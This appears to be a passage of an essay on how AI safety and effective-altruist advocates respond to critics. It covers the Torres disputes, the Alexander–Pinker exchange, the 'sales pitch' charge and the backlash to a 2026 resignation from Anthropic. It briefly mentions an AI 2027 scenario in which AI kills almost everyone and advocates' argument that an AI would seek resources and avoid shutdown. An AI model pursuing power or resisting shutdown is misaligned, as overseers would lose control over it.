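Other users looked for ways to support Halstead without drawing more attention to Torres. One suggested letting readers agree with a post without making it more prominent. Another, who had downvoted the letter despite strongly agreeing with it, wanted that option. Nanda liked the idea but expected people to keep upvoting such posts out of indignation. Someone else said people also upvoted out of sympathy, or because they hoped a popular post would pressure the Bulletin.

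Nanda's objection is strongest for a forum whose readers mostly trusted MacAskill already. They didn't much need a correction, and people who had read the accusation in the Bulletin were unlikely to see one on the forum. The letter was still worth writing for the editor and for anyone who later searched for the accusation. Halstead could have got most of that benefit by sending it to the Bulletin and publishing it without a long discussion.

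Torres rejects the accusation of misrepresentation. In *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*, a post on their Substack, they point out that their articles are full of links and long quotations, and say that reputable scholars have made the same criticisms in peer-reviewed work. They also describe two years of harassment. In October 2022, someone using a pseudonym published an article accusing Torres of harassing people and promoted it in hundreds of tweets. Torres says the same account threatened them with physical violence. A similar article appeared in November under the name Mark Fuentes. Torres says it makes false claims, takes old screenshots out of context and quotes drafts that Torres had taken down.

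Torres suspects Halstead, whom they fell out with in 2019 over an article about the psychologist Steven Pinker. They say the earlier pseudonymous article contained screenshots identical to ones that Halstead and an anonymous user had posted on the EA Forum. The evidence is circumstantial because anyone who saw the screenshots could have saved them, and Torres says the post isn't meant to draw a definitive conclusion. Torres also accuses Halstead of harassing one of their editors and two of the editor's superiors. People are entitled to ask for corrections to articles about them, but a writer may reasonably see repeated complaints to their employers as an attempt to make them lose work.

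In the argument about whether to answer Torres, commenters under JWS's posts cited the Fuentes article as a reason for caution, and one thought it reflected badly on any venue that hosted Torres. But an article about a critic's past conduct doesn't show onlookers whether longtermists neglect climate change. If such an article is inaccurate or comes with threats, it also gives the critic a grievance that onlookers will take seriously.

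### Did ignoring Torres fail?

When JWS raised the question in November 2023, critics were starting to portray Open Philanthropy as a shadowy group with sinister political influence, and JWS wanted someone there to think about a response. In JWS's view, EA had done nothing about Torres, who had then gained a large media presence, popularised TESCREAL and become a standard source for critical articles.

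Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that any response would have prevented this. He called "ignore it" a "really really solid heuristic" at a time when conflict attracts clicks, and had previously argued that the silent majority can often see a bad critic's mistakes without help. JWS agreed that nobody could have stopped Torres from turning against EA, but thought Torres's influence could have been smaller. JWS thought that many people sympathised with Torres partly because they saw so little pushback when the claims first appeared in major outlets.

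Some people had answered Torres. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* accepted many of Torres's criticisms of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but argued that newer versions of longtermism avoid them. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* replied at length to two of Torres's essays and was written for newcomers to the subject. Both appeared on the EA Forum, where few newcomers would find them. One reader suggested adapting the longer reply for Aeon or Current Affairs, the magazines that had published Torres, partly because Wikipedia editors prefer to cite established publications. Another feared that this would send more people to the original essays and preferred a new article in favour of longtermism. A third thought this sounded like hiding criticism because the stakes were high, the kind of reasoning Torres had warned about.

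JWS later conceded that "ignore it" might not be literally accurate, but still thought it was close to what had happened. The record doesn't settle the disagreement with Ngo. The Bulletin printed the accusation after hearing the denial, which suggests that even a prompt, factual answer can fail. But nobody had made a sustained effort to reach Torres's readers, so nobody knows what that would have achieved.

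chinscratch favoured replies that were "calm, boring, and factual". These would not get Torres to retract anything, but fewer onlookers might spread the claims once they saw that there was another side. chinscratch also approved of a holiday fundraiser that Torres had run with Nathan Young, an effective altruist. As chinscratch remembered it, the money went to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty.

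A user called Larks thought the fundraiser had probably done harm, because it legitimized Torres and most of the donations would probably have gone to other EA causes anyway. chinscratch replied that any legitimation was mutual, that GiveDirectly was the main beneficiary, and that Torres's left-leaning readers might become curious about effective giving and about why some thoughtful people are longtermists. Neither user had figures on who donated. If most donors were EAs, Larks has the better argument about money, but the fundraiser could still have improved relations with Torres's readers.

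In an earlier discussion, in June 2023, David Mathers supported correcting Torres's false statements but pointed out that factual replies could not resolve outsiders' alarm at views that EAs really hold, or at least take seriously. His example was a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the number of people who will ever live and a 49% chance of killing everyone. MacAskill had said in an interview that always refusing such gambles was hard to defend, though he would want better odds. Mathers doubted that it would reassure anyone to hear that an EA was merely uncertain about such a view. If a critic describes a view like this correctly, its holders have to defend it or give it up.

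titotal doubted that more rebuttals of Torres would have prevented the hostility between people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about extinction. When Google pushed Gebru out after she had pointed out such harms, almost nobody concerned with extinction supported her. titotal looked through a list of supporters and could not find a single prominent EA. JWS agreed that supporting Gebru might have been a very cheap way to show solidarity, and might have kept her from becoming Torres's ally.

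Mathers asked what solidarity would mean in practice, arguing that kind words would achieve little and that spending EA money on present harms would need to do more good than spending it elsewhere. titotal imagined a council in which 30% of members care about present harms and 30% about extinction. Neither bloc could pass a law alone, but together they could pass a bill that covers both concerns. A user called harfe objected that the real situation was little like this council and that titotal still had not said what EAs should fund. titotal thought that the best time to build the alliance had been several years earlier, but that repairing relations would still leave both groups better off.

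## Three disputes of autumn 2026

On the night of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years there and at its rival OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, backed him up and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. In *Washington wakes to the politics of doom*, Tharp (2026) wrote that the following week showed how unprepared American politicians were. Many people were hearing about the danger for the first time, and several AI risk advocates decided to answer their critics because so many were watching.

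### Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast from April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has publicly doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Some of Pinker's social media posts annoyed Alexander, who challenged him on 20 September to a public debate with money at stake. Alexander accused Pinker of making or sharing personal attacks on people who worry about AI, such as claims that they are afraid only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid.

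Pinker (2026) turned the challenge down in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette on 26 September. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they force a complicated question into two positions, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one and hadn't found it edifying, though his side won. He agreed with Alexander that bets are useful, but thought people should bet on predictions they can check rather than on an audience vote.

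Pinker also apologised for any unintended offence and said he admired Alexander and had never criticised him publicly. He still thought most doom scenarios were preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. This answers only part of the complaint, because Alexander was objecting to remarks about a whole group, and a claim that people fear AI because they are male is about the people. Pinker replied that his main contribution was a set of arguments, and listed four.

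Alexander (2026) responded on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on stage. He addressed the four arguments before Pinker's honour, so that readers who only cared about AI could stop partway.

In a passage that appears in the quotation collection *Steven Pinker*, Alexander had once told readers to treat Pinker as a black box that produces ideas, keeping the good ones and rejecting the rest, instead of asking whether his views on AI had cost him their respect. That works for readers who will check the ideas, but by 2026 Alexander was complaining about Pinker's effect on "the mass discourse", where many people won't check them.

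### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Pinker's first argument was that advocates treat intelligence as an amount of power. They picture a scale running from animals through dull and clever people to AI, then to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Such a system is also limited by what observation and experiment have revealed about the world. For example, an AI that designs a drug still has to wait for someone to test it. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed that September in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), also finds the idea of "intelligence" problematic and thinks AI makers understand it too narrowly.

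Alexander replied that he needs only an everyday comparison: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will overtake people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below human level.

Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 both men joined an email discussion about whether larger language models would keep improving. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* includes Aaronson's account, in which Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Aaronson and Alexander by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that the models of the time could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected later models to get such questions right and,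 by his account, Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could answer them easily, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem in mathematics.

Alexander's other evidence comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander cited studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He said AI models follow the same pattern, since the ones that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills.

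Alexander is right about the pace of progress, and Pinker's doubts about it now look wrong. But the pattern across models doesn't show that intelligence is one thing, because developers have given each generation more computing power and data, which could improve many separate skills at once, much as a country that gets richer tends to improve both its roads and its hospitals. *g* also has no bearing on Pinker's point about experiments. The main question is how much protection the need for experiments provides. An AI could be dangerous without knowing everything if it were much better than people at things that bring power, such as persuasion or hacking, and some of those may need few slow experiments.

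### Whether the hostility helped

Pinker replied again on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Quillette listed it as a 52-minute read, compared with eight minutes for his first letter. He wrote that the most likely year according to "AI 2027" was 2027, "about six weeks from now", though he added that the authors' median estimates were later. A quick reader might conclude that they expected everyone to die in 2027, although the scene in which the AI kills people, which Pinker had just quoted, takes place in mid-2030.

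In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) judged the contest in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and gave Pinker the lead. Robbins used the joke to make a serious complaint that the two men agree AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, and that the public would struggle to tell what they were fighting about. Robbins also picked out a disagreement that deserved more attention. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand control to AI. Evidence about how much control companies and governments are giving to AI would help settle this disagreement.

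The challenge got both men to write down arguments that others can check. But the 2022 discussion, without any challenge, had already produced a disagreement about what the next models would do, which was settled when those models came out. The hostility in 2026 made the exchange longer and started a second quarrel about conduct, without clearly improving the arguments. A bet on a specific prediction, which Pinker said he preferred, would have suited the question better than a debate or a 52-minute essay.

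Advocates had wondered about Pinker's sincerity before. When Émile Torres criticised the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*, a commenter on the EA Forum post *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* praised Torres for tracing misused quotations to their sources, but thought Pinker meant well and would be open to a more balanced discussion "if it started out on the right foot". In 2022, readers on the Alignment Forum thought he was simply unfamiliar with the main arguments. One objected to his remark that advocates imagine AI developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". Advocates actually argue that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help an AI achieve almost any goal.

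"Bad faith" doesn't fit Pinker well. The length of his replies is weak evidence, since someone could write for 52 minutes without caring whether any of it was true. He also apologised, set out his arguments for an opponent to attack and came back to defend them, which is stronger evidence of good faith. Misdescribing the other side for years would count against him, but unfamiliarity explains that at least as well as indifference to the truth. Alexander doesn't need the label. If Pinker did share insults about people who fear AI, advocates can object to them even if he believed them.

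Nobody can tell from the exchange whether onlookers changed their minds. Pinker remained interested in the subject, and four days after his essay he was the guest on a podcast episode that Shermer (2026) titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. Alexander's challenge may have helped turn Pinker from a critic who posted occasional remarks into one with a long, prepared case.

### The charge that the warnings are a sales pitch

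Coxon seems to have expected people to doubt his motives. His farewell note, quoted in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), included the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt." Critics soon said that it was one, or at least worked like one.

Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that claims that AI could end the human race make its developers' work seem like the most important in the world and deserving of enormous investment, while drawing public attention away from the damage AI is already doing. He used the term "criti-hype", coined by the scholar Lee Vinsel for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect, that the industry had spent years setting the terms of debate and promoting a myth of brilliant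 men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists, he argued, then treated those men as the natural authorities on whether the inventions were dangerous.

In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) described another version, in which frightened voters demand regulation and the biggest companies help write it. The rules then make new models so expensive to develop that smaller rivals never catch up. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the reaction to Coxon a "psy op".

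Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to all these stories on 15 October. Nobody can observe a motive directly, but people can check what a claim about one implies. If companies invented the danger to make money, people outside them should be less worried than people inside, and the warnings should have begun only once there was something to sell.

Alexander showed that neither is true. He cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at big AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Worried researchers may have been more likely to take part, but that is unlikely to account for so large a group.

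Other people gave up money or jobs. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the field's most prestigious award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, turned to activism the same year. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

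The warnings are also older than the companies. In 2013, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, discussed the danger of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they would cooperate.

Alexander's third argument was that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September give this some support. According to Ough, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, which would be bad for the companies trying to build it. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, rejected the extinction claims but thought they might strengthen the movement against big technology companies. But Jacobin's article pointed out that years of such warnings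 haven't hurt business.

Alexander's evidence makes a deliberate plot very unlikely. It weakens Seymour's and Ball's arguments much less, because neither depends on a plot. Seymour wrote in Jacobin that he did not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger, and Ball thought the companies had come to believe their own myth. Amodei's early fears fit Seymour's account, in which people who fear AI decide to build it themselves before someone less careful does. A company can sincerely believe in the danger and still learn that talking about it attracts investors, like the advertiser in Benquo's example who keeps whatever works without asking why.

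Sincerity is also weak evidence of who would benefit from a particular law. Amodei could have been honestly afraid in 2013 and still favour rules in 2026 that his company can afford and a smaller one can't. To judge who benefits, onlookers would have to read the rules and work out what compliance would cost.

It also doesn't show that the warnings are correct. On that question, Seymour argued separately that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers describe it as having goals because this helps them predict its output, then mistakenly treat the description as a cause of what it does. An advocate could reply that a chess program's "goal" of winning is also only a description, and people still lose to it. Establishing what Amodei believed in 2013 wouldn't settle this disagreement.

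### The backlash after Coxon's resignation

Some attacks on Coxon were personal and false. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) considers extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy but defends Coxon's record. He had seen lies about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, a description of Coxon as an entry-level employee, and a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. Sceptics may trust this correction more than one from Coxon's allies, because Marcus had no wish to help Coxon's argument.

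Parker Thayer, a researcher, argued that Coxon's thread was the start of a well-funded publicity campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer's evidence, as Ough reports it, was that people who fear AI had shared the thread within minutes and belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. Thayer named Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports those funders, have also invested in Anthropic. They say they invested to help steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI.

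In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) investigated the people making such accusations. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that had promoted hostile claims about AI safety. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or argued that existing liability law could substitute for regulation. Each line of attack became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

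Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups that work for the industry. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and three groups that oppose AI regulation: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as industry hype. He admitted that well-funded groups also promote AI safety, and that people should be sceptical of any powerful interest group.

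Johnston runs The Midas Project, a campaign group that investigates AI companies. Model Republic, which published the analysis, links to the group's social media accounts. Johnston has discussed on the Future of Life Institute podcast how OpenAI subpoenaed him. His figures could still be right, but readers should know that one side of the dispute collected them.

The larger problem is that Johnston searched for hostile posts, so he was bound to find them, and he can't say what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. In *AI discourse analyzed*, an EA Forum user avoided this by ranking influential accounts and then collecting about 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so, whatever their views. Doing the same for the weeks before and after 8 September could show whether accounts with industry ties had changed more than others.

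A sudden rise in hostile posts is also weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, and many people who disliked it would have said so at about the same time without being told to. Thayer's case for coordination has the same weakness, because people who already feared AI had an obvious reason to share the thread quickly.

Payments would be better evidence than the timing of posts. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell reported in November that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most disclosed nothing, but one labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group with connections to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen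 and Ben Horowitz. The report doesn't show that anyone paid for the attacks on Coxon.

Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, has made a similar accusation against the other side. In a New York Post article that a blogger quotes in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, he described a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" with no regard for the risk that America will fall behind. This doesn't answer the question of paid posts. The article cited a report by the Bull Moose Project, which said donors around Moskovitz had given more than $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, and that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. The blogger called the article deceptive. The $611 million total does combine election donations with grants to nonprofits, so readers can't tell how much went to politicians.

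Both sides have a lot of money. Leading the Future, a political committee, started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and the investor Ron Conway, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By October the committee had gone a quarter without a new donation, and committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of election funding. Public First Action, a pro-safety group, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to *The Influence Machine*. It was also spending $15 million to win over conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). If industry money discredited an argument, Anthropic's donation would discredit some safety advocates too.

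Knowing who pays is most useful when people are relying on someone's word, or on the impression that many strangers have independently reached the same view. Someone who learns that 80 enthusiastic accounts probably had the same sponsor should count them as roughly one opinion. But knowing the sponsor doesn't help anyone decide whether liability law can replace regulation. An advocate has to answer that claim directly, perhaps by pointing out that a company can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that kills everyone. A defender of liability could reply that most accidents would be much smaller, and that the threat of lawsuits over those would make companies more careful.

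Some critics have no sponsor to expose. Duncan, a software engineer, published a long essay on his own website eight days after Coxon resigned. He argued that the rationalist community's history, including abusive experiments and race science, matters now that its alumni are asking the public to trust them about AI. To answer him, advocates would have to say which accusations are true and why people should believe their warnings anyway.
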